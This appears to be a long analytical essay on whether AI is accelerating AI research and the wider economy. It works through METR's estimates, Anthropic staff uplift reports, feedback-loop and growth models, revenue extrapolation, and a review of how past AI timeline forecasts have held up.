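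| Elasticity of software progress to labour | Labour needed for 2× software progress | Labour needed for 3× software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.5× | 7.4× |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4× | 9× |
| 0.33 | 8× | 27× |
| 0.3 | 10× | 39× |

The first row uses a value suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The third corresponds to Ho and Whitfill's guess that compute makes up two thirds of research costs, and the last matches the labour exponent in Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

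Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset the rising difficulty of research, so software improved at a steady rate. Staff numbers are still growing at roughly the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep increasing to sustain a faster pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about tenfold after several months of accelerated progress.

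The idea production function gives a similar figure. Suppose software efficiency normally triples each year but has improved 2.5 times as fast for the past three months. It is now 3^(1.5/4) ≈ 1.5 times as high as it would otherwise have been. If β is 1, research is also 1.5 times as hard, which takes 1.5² ≈ 2.3 times as much labour to offset. The faster pace requires 2.5² ≈ 6.3 times as much, and multiplying the two gives about 14 times as much labour.

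If software had improved that fast for a full year, the same calculation would require an uplift of about 170. Nobody at Anthropic reports anything close to that. The model therefore matches the measurements only if AI began contributing heavily only recently, or if ideas get harder to find more slowly than the calculation assumes. METR's view that other factors mattered more than AI in late 2025 is consistent with the first possibility.

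Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, so that they think, read, write and do everything else ten times faster. This is different from having ten times as many employees.

### Can staff tell how much AI helps them?

Anthropic's staff report an uplift close to Cotra's estimate. In October, their average estimate was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. These figures come from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats them as very loose evidence.

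People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them at all. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers did tasks with or without AI, assigned at random. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower on average. Kwa (2026) attributes part of this error to inexperience with AI, which is less of a problem at Anthropic in 2026.

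A gain in speed is also different from a gain in value. METR (2026) asked technical workers about both in a survey published in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimates of the increase in the value of the work ranged from 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question. An employee who can write a program in ten minutes instead of two hours will write many programs that were not worth two hours. If the same proportions held at Anthropic, a 12-fold gain in speed would correspond to a 5.6- to 8-fold gain in value. That is within Cotra's initial range of 4 to 9 but below the tenfold uplift she now thinks is necessary.

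In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found other problems with the company's earlier surveys: a small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. In a survey the following month, employees' median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter test, which is whether Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up for employees who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. According to the post, an uplift that large was very unlikely with the models of the time.

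Kwa tries to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code employees produce. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor at Anthropic added about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If coding and other work matter equally, the uplift is

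8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

This result hardly changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other. If they are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers would use the time AI saves mostly for other work. To produce eight times as much code in less coding time, they would need to write 23 times as much per hour, and the uplift would be 2.75. With an elasticity of 2, researchers would spend 83% of their time coding, so they would need to write only 4.8 times as much per hour, and the uplift would be 2.91.

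Code quality makes a bigger difference. Developers in METR's trial wrote more lines when they used AI, 1.83 times as many by Kwa's central estimate, which has a wide margin of error. If code at Anthropic has become longer to the same degree, the true increase in output is 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. Kwa's overall estimate for coding tools is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

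Cotra's method also works in reverse, estimating the pace of overall progress from an uplift in labour. The table shows the results, assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that software used to contribute half of AI progress. The results are somewhat too high because the calculation leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

| Source of the uplift estimate | Labour uplift | Pace of software progress | Pace of overall progress |
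|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, from code written in spring 2026 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Anthropic survey, March 2026 | 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| Cotra, autumn 2026 | 10× | 3.2× | 2.1× |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | 12× | 3.5× | 2.2× |

Even the lowest estimate implies that overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, which would not surprise METR. The uplift may have risen considerably between spring and October, as Anthropic's models improved. The self-reports therefore support the view that AI is speeding up research, but they are too unreliable to show whether the overall factor is closer to 1.3 or 2.

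### Why progress can double without sustaining its own acceleration

In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that feedback from AI to AI research was still too weak for progress to keep accelerating if outside inputs, such as staff and training compute, stopped growing. METR's finding two months later doesn't contradict this, because METR estimated the current speed of progress, not whether acceleration could sustain itself.

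Their threshold, a 15% increase in research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, follows from how benchmark scores rise with compute. The index rises by about 6.5 × ln(3) ≈ 7 points each time effective compute triples. If the returns to research effort, r, are 1, tripling software efficiency also makes further progress three times as hard. AI that scores seven points higher must therefore triple research effort to keep the pace of progress constant, which is about 15% per point on a logarithmic scale.

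They estimate that the actual increase is about 9% per point, by spreading the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's March survey over a 16-point rise in the index (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. Let s be the strength of the loop, with 1 as the threshold. When r is 1, software efficiency grows at the same rate as research effort in the long run. Research effort grows partly because companies add staff and chips, at a rate g₀, and partly because better software makes AI more useful, which contributes s·g. The growth rate of software, g, is therefore

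g = g₀ + s·g, or g = g₀ / (1 − s).

The 9% estimate gives s = 6.5 × ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.56. Software then improves 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop, which is within Cotra's range of 2 to 3. But if companies stopped adding staff and chips, g₀ would fall to zero and progress would gradually slow.

The 9% figure probably overstates the effect, because it treats an uplift in labour as an equal uplift in all research inputs. If labour accounts for only half of research effort, s is 0.28 and software improves 1.4 times as fast. On the other hand, the formula leaves out growth in training compute, which also makes AI better at research.

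Under the same formula, a modest increase in s could raise the multiplier a great deal. The multiplier is 2.3 when s is 0.56, 5 when s is 0.8, and 10 when s is 0.9. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is strengthening, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The newer self-reports don't show whether it has strengthened further. Between March and October, the reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 4 to 12. If the index rose at 14 points a year, it gained about eight points in that time, and s is about 0.87. If the index rose twice as fast, s is about 0.44, because the same gain in uplift is spread over twice as many points. The two uplift figures also come from different kinds of polls.

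Part of the recent acceleration may come from companies shifting research compute to coding agents, which they cannot continue at this pace for long. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If such a share rose from 0.2% to 20%, it could grow only fivefold more before reaching 100%. Cunningham and colleagues left this surge out of their estimate of research effort because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running agents.

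Two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. In a note published by METR (2026), they list several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's investigators saw nothing obvious at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of their analysis.

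### Could something other than AI explain the acceleration?

Anthropic's benchmark scores jumped with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether a larger model alone caused the jump. According to leaked information, Mythos belongs to a new tier larger than Anthropic's Opus models. A one-time increase in model size would make scores jump once and then return to roughly their old rate of growth.

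Data from unreleased models make this explanation less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump followed by normal progress. The newer internal models continued the faster trend, and the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included them. The estimate should have fallen if there had been only a one-time jump, though a few more months of data can't show that the faster pace will last.

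METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. This finding matters because companies have usually improved their models by training them with more compute. But spending could still have contributed if Anthropic hired researchers faster or gave them more compute for experiments, and one employee thought hiring was the main cause.

The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's scores rose by 14 points a year before October 2025 and by 27 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 19 points, perhaps because the index understated some of the company's older models, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. It offers two explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

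*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily to the benchmarks it uses internally. This would inflate the scores, but it could explain an acceleration only if the tuning had increased since October 2025. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its best models, so small differences in scores near the top have a larger effect on the estimates.

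The benchmarks' most important limit is that they consist of well-specified tasks. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define and grade. AI that speeds up only the well-specified parts of research could double benchmark progress while people still have to decide what is worth studying. According to METR, AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this may soon change.

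The rival explanations could more plausibly reduce the acceleration than eliminate it. A slow baseline could lower the estimate to 1.4, and hiring could account for more than METR's figure of about 20%. Several of these explanations would have to hold at once to bring AI's contribution close to zero, and that would also mean the changes in how Anthropic's researchers work have had little effect on its results.

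### How the estimate changes a forecast

The AI Futures Project updated its growth model with METR's estimate within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. METR's figures give a similar speedup (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74) if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

They then kept only the simulations in which the speed-up from AI in November 2026 matched this estimate. Their model had given such a large speed-up by that date a very low probability, so this removed most simulations. The remaining ones tended to have parameter values that make AI improve quickly, such as high research taste in 2026, so they also predict faster progress from now on.

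The forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher". Lifland and colleagues define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They compared the model's result with several simpler calculations:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
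| Linear extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much uplift each index point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

The model gives the earliest date mainly for two reasons. In a typical matching simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, a higher level than the simple extrapolation assumes. Unlike most of the simpler methods, the model also includes further acceleration as AI automates more of the work.

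The predicted date depends on the past speed-up as well as the current one. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because many of the histories that reached 1.7-fold in November had been accelerating more steeply than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 implies.

Cotra's extrapolation is about as fast. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, naively extrapolating it implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on s in the formula for the feedback loop. Progress keeps accelerating if s is above 1, but settles at a higher, constant pace if s is below 1 and outside inputs grow steadily.

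Matching the model to one number can also mislead, because the simulations can produce a high speed-up only through the mechanisms and parameters in the model. If Anthropic's recent progress came partly from a temporary cause that the model leaves out, such as a large shift of compute towards coding agents, anyone using this method would mistake that cause for a lasting one. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong, including errors in its structure, but reached no strong conclusions.

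Their starting figure is also uncertain. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues used the same figure for May, so there would be little evidence of a sharp rise since then.

All the forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The agreement between their methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most use data from Anthropic and several depend on the same estimate of recent progress or the same self-reports. An error in those inputs would move several of the dates together.

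## Would faster AI progress transform the wider economy?

Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, world output might still grow by only about 3% a year for some time afterwards. To speed up AI research, AI has to be good at improving AI software, but for the economy to grow by 30% a year, it would have to do a large share of all paid work, including nursing, wiring buildings and negotiating contracts. Evidence that AI will speed up AI research is therefore only indirect evidence that the economy will grow that fast.

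### When research ability and economic ability come apart

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability that sustains the research loop from the broad capability that raises economic output. For broad capability to accelerate along with the software,

strength of the research loop + change in pass-through > 1.

Pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1% improvement in software, and the second term measures how it changes as software improves. Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, but pass-through falls by 0.5% for every 1% improvement in software. Each doubling of software efficiency then makes software improve 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 times as fast as before. But the total is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so broad capability grows 2^(0.7−1) ≈ 0.81 times as fast as before.

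Pass-through might fall if data ran short in fields where results are hard to check, but it could also rise suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this could happen if a narrow system discovered how to make AI learn new jobs from very few examples.

There is little evidence on how strongly output responds to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

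### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on output from what AI could already do. The method needs two quantities, which Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) describes as the share of economic activity that AI affects and the cost savings from using it. Erdil sets out the inputs:

| Step | Value |
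|---|---|
| US tasks exposed to language models, as a share of wages | 20% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% |
| **Share of tasks affected** (20% × 23%) | **4.6%** |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 30% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 50% |
| **Saving in total cost** (30% × 50%) | **15%** |

Multiplying the two results gives 4.6% × 15% ≈ 0.7% more output after ten years, or less than 0.1% a year. (Erdil gets 0.8% by converting the 15% saving into a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%.)

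Erdil considers this estimate reasonable for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better". But, as with extrapolation in general, he objects that it leaves out tasks that AI couldn't yet do, and he expects most of the economic gains to come from those tasks. The 23% figure is also a poor guide to language models because it comes from a study of computer vision.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose half of all tasks are exposed, 80% of those are worth automating, and AI cuts total costs on them by 40%. In Erdil's version of the calculation, productivity rises by 67% (1/0.6 − 1) on 40% of tasks, so output rises by about 27%. Over ten years that is still only 2.4% a year, because the calculation counts a single saving on each task. It leaves out faster research and reinvestment of the gains, so it could hardly produce growth of 30% a year with any plausible inputs.

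The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points to productivity growth each year, or about 7% over a decade. Slow adoption gives some support to Acemoglu's low figure, because better AI doesn't raise output in firms that don't use it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

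### How one slow task can hold back an economy

Growth models include investment and research. In 2017 Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model in which production consists of many essential tasks and AI automates some of them, as earlier machines did. The remaining tasks may limit growth, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates both production and research.

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, and machines become infinitely good at some of them while people carry on with the others as before. The effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

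| Tasks automated | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1.11× | 1.05× |
| 5 of 10 | 2× | 1.35× |
| 9 of 10 | 10× | 2.7× |
| 10 of 10 | unlimited | unlimited |

In general, if the automated tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this formula to the United States. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3, the value they prefer. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in all the work that people could do remotely at a computer, about a third of GDP, would raise output by just under 20%.

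That last figure assumes that the displaced office workers produce nothing else. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the current workers, the labour available for those jobs would double. The same kind of formula then gives a gain of about 48%, which is much larger but is a one-time gain and still far from a transformed economy.

To forecast growth over time, Jones and Tonetti let machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research, which creates a feedback loop between automation and new ideas. They simulate two futures:

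| | Machines improve as they have across US business | Machines improve as they have in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' productivity gain relative to people's | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |

In the faster scenario, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines can eventually do everything. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the slower scenario, these two cases look the same for about 75 years. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the slow tasks.

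The historical measurements behind these simulations are weak. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum advantage of machines across US business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The larger dispute is about whether past automation is a good guide to AI. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider possible. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. But the speed of automation matters too. Even Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario bases its pace on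 the history of computers, while effective compute for AI grows at least tenfold a year. Effective compute isn't the same as productivity, though, so the two rates aren't interchangeable.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economy, also includes bottlenecks but predicts much faster growth. In the model, an imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI. Spending on AI pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. Some of the compute trains AI systems to do more tasks, and the rest runs them as digital workers. These workers raise output, part of which pays for more compute.

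Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth accelerates mainly because an economy can add digital workers much faster than human ones. With the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. For growth above 30%, AI must be able to do about 50 to 70% of tasks.

Much of the apparent contradiction between these results and Jones and Tonetti's comes from two inputs, σ and the speed of automation. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.61, compared with their 0.3. By the formula above, infinitely good machines for 30% of the economy would raise output by 73% at the higher value and 17% at the lower one. Over three years, those gains would mean growth of about 20% or 5% a year. Over thirty years, even the 73% gain would add less than 2% a year. A forecast of explosive growth therefore depends heavily on how quickly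 automation spreads, which GATE derives from compute rather than from past experience with machines.

Potlogea and Ho also tested the model with workers who can't change jobs, uncertain investors, and developers who capture only part of the value of their research. With all three obstacles, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

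GATE is much less convincing about dates. By default, it forecasts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also puts the optimal investment in AI in 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. By comparison, Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the AI build-out will cost a total of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. Allowing for uncertainty and uncaptured value lowers GATE's first-year investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%.

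Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, since full automation could be worth much of the $50 trillion or so that workers earn each year. They acknowledge that the model may instead be wrong in ways that investors can see. Either way, investment drives GATE's loop, so a forecast that starts with far too much investment will put the acceleration too early.

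Epoch AI advises against treating GATE's results as precise predictions and lists omissions, some of which make its growth estimates too high and others too low. The model assumes that AI can do any task given enough compute, even tasks that would also need robots. It leaves out data shortages, competition between companies and political opposition. Local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. GATE also leaves out AI's effect on other technologies, such as medicine or energy, which would make growth faster. It rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion of the usual kind, so it can't show how one would affect the economy.

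### Extrapolating AI revenue

Forecasters can avoid all these parameters by extrapolating AI revenue. Revenue has an advantage over benchmark scores because customers pay only for AI they expect to be useful, even when the work is messy.

Suppose AI developers earned $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and their revenue grows 4.1-fold annually. Reaching $100 trillion, roughly the current output of the whole world, requires a 5,000-fold increase. That takes

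ln(5,000)/ln(4.1) ≈ 6.0 years,

so revenue gets there around the end of 2031. The next table compares this with two other assumptions. In the second column, revenue triples each year, which is about the rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for AI companies in general. In the last, growth starts at 4.1-fold but its logarithm shrinks by a fifth each year, so revenue grows 3.1-fold in the second year, 2.5-fold in the third, and so on.

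| End of year | 4.1-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 4.1-fold, then slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 2027 | $336 billion | $180 billion | $254 billion |
| 2029 | $5.7 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 2031 | $95 trillion | $15 trillion | $3.6 trillion |

At threefold growth, revenue reaches $100 trillion in autumn 2033, less than two years later. On the slowing curve, it levels off at about $23 trillion. The slowing curve is still above the threefold one in 2027, so the next year or two of data may not be enough to tell which kind of curve revenue is following.

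The fast column's revenue figures also depend on the economic transformation they are supposed to help predict. AI revenue would rise by about $72 trillion during 2031 alone. In an economy of today's size, customers couldn't pay that much without giving up most of their other spending, so world output would already have to be growing extraordinarily fast. The past growth of AI revenue is no evidence that it will be, because small companies can grow quickly by taking sales from others, while an industry as large as the world economy would have no other sales left to take.

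Revenue is also an imperfect measure of AI's contribution to output. GDP counts only the value each business adds, so a company that resells another developer's AI adds the full sale price to total revenue but only its own margin to GDP. Competition can lower prices, and therefore revenue, even as people use more AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that people value chatbots at far more than the companies earn from them.

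The trend in AI developers' revenue is most useful for the next few years, while AI is still a small part of the economy. It can help show whether sales could pay for the next round of data centres. Outside investors currently provide most of these developers' budgets, so if investors became less optimistic, spending could fall even while revenue grew.

### Output and productivity in late 2026

AI has already affected US output, but mainly through construction and share prices. Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that the data-centre boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Investment in data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imported equipment accounted for about one percentage point of that, and imports don't add to GDP. The rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more, brings the total to about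 0.6%.

These figures come from simulations with the Federal Reserve's main economic model, which tends to show small responses, as Furman notes in *What If?*. The figures also exclude any productivity gain from using AI. Building a data centre would have the same effect on demand even if its chips then sat idle, so the 0.3% isn't a test of Acemoglu's estimate or GATE's.

Productivity is a better test of whether AI is transforming the economy. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's economy-wide effect on productivity still appears small, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. Furman sees signs of a gain from AI but calls them "debatable and not large".

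Output per hour can also rise because firms buy more equipment or work their existing staff and machines harder. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. A Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes both effects grew by only 0.07%.

The figures are evidence against forecasts in which AI would already have transformed the economy. Output per hour is growing at about half the 4.2% rate at which Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario begins, and nothing suggests that GATE's 23% growth is a year away. The figures can't show which of the more cautious forecasts is right. Acemoglu's estimate implies less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is far too little to detect given how much productivity growth varies. Aghion and Bunel's 0.7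 points would be easier to detect, but that would still take several years and require economists to rule out other causes.

A weak effect today is also a poor guide to the next few years if AI's contribution is growing quickly. If AI now added 0.1 percentage points to annual growth and that contribution quadrupled every year, it would reach 6.4 points after three years. The data for late 2026 would look the same if the contribution instead stayed at 0.1 points indefinitely.

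## Which forecasts have come closer so far?

It is too early to check forecasts of 30% economic growth, but the dates of some forecasts of AI's abilities have passed. The fast trend that began in 2024 has matched those results most closely, and most forecasters expected too little progress. Forecast dates for fully automated AI research have moved both earlier and later by several years, and it hasn't happened.

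### Forecasts from computing power

The oldest quantitative forecasts start from the computing power of the human brain and ask when AI developers will have enough to match it.

| Forecaster | Made in | Date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, roboticist | 1988 | 2010 |
| Moravec again | 1999 | 2040 |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor, and Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind | about 2000 | late 2020s |
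| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | 2050 (median) |
| Tom Davidson | 2023 | about 2040 |

Only Moravec's first date has passed, and it was wrong. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates fall within the range that many forecasters now expect, but judging them accurate for that reason assumes today's forecasts are right. If human-level AI arrived in 2050, Cotra's date would be the closest in the table.

The inputs to these forecasts are easier to score. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how much compute a dollar would buy, so they more or less predicted the data-centre boom. But they expected software efficiency to improve by 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. Cotra's estimate relied mainly on one study of a single image-recognition task. Over five years, 30% a year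 compounds to a factor of 3.7 and 200% to a factor of 243. That 65-fold difference equals about three years of growth in training compute at fourfold a year.

Updating Davidson's model with the faster growth in compute and software moves its forecast from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Only the inputs change, so the revision doesn't test the model's equations, whose main prediction is about what happens once AI does much of the research.

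### Forecasts from trends

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that METR's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, but Cotra chose a higher figure because growth might have sped up.

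Seven weeks later, after METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The horizon reported in November, about a working week, is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. It was measured on a different set of tasks, so it doesn't confirm or refute either forecast. Going from five hours to 40 in a year takes a doubling every four months, while reaching 100 hours by December would have required one about every three months.

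Ryan Greenblatt first overestimated AI progress, then underestimated it. At the start of 2025, he thought AI might plausibly reach an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He then cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and predicted that the horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5, that pace would have led to a horizon of about 15 hours by November 2026, well short of the reported 40.

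He had noted that the faster growth in 2025 might have been a one-time jump from OpenAI's o3, followed by slower progress. That was a reasonable reading of a few months of data, but the fast trend continued.

The same uncertainty misled many others. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts by AI researchers, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and himself with what happened:

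| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | passed in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
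| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were already higher than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that the progress they expected within six months took six to 18 months. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

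Todd explains that his early forecasts were often halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one. A single mistake about the trend could have caused several of the misses, so the five rows of the table are not independent tests. Extending the faster trend would have produced better forecasts, but that trend was less than a year old when Todd made his formal forecasts in August 2025.

### How one group's forecast moved

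Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues have produced the best-documented series of combined forecasts. *AI 2027* (2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives during 2027, which they considered the most likely single year. The most likely year can be earlier than the median, which is the year when the total probability reaches 50%. For example, if someone gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spreads the rest over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029.

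According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

| Published | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | superhuman AI, most likely in 2027 | |
| December 2025 | fully automated coding: Kokotajlo 2029, Lifland 2032 | new model |
| April 2026 | the same milestone: mid-2028 and mid-2030 | new data and one new judgment |
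| August 2026 | slightly earlier | new methods, with little effect on the dates |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | new data |

The dates are for different milestones, so they can't be compared directly. In the group's model, a superhuman AI researcher comes after fully automated coding, so the last revision is larger than the difference between the dates.

The December revision moved the model's forecast date for automated coding later by three to five years. About seven months of the shift came from new data, and most of the rest came from changes to the model.

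In April, the forecasts returned to earlier dates, mostly because of new data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites METR's new task set and the results of three new models. Kokotajlo's estimate of the time horizon's doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell from 5.5 to 4.5.

But Kokotajlo also changed his judgment of the 80% time horizon that automated coding would require, lowering it from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, which could explain around a third of his total shift.

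In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reduced their reliance on time horizons by adding two other indicators, revenue and coding uplift. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the extra speed from AI (uplift minus 1) doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that fully automated coding would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes

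5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

giving a date of about May 2028. All three methods gave him nearly the same answer, and he took this as some reason for more confidence.

Less than three months later, METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic changed the forecast again. With Kokotajlo's August settings, the model gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, everyone in the group expected one in 2027. The earlier agreement between the three methods had not indicated that such a large revision was likely.

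Not all forecasters agree on the new date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that AI is speeding up research much more than he had expected, and moves his own dates earlier.

### The speed-up that the model made unlikely

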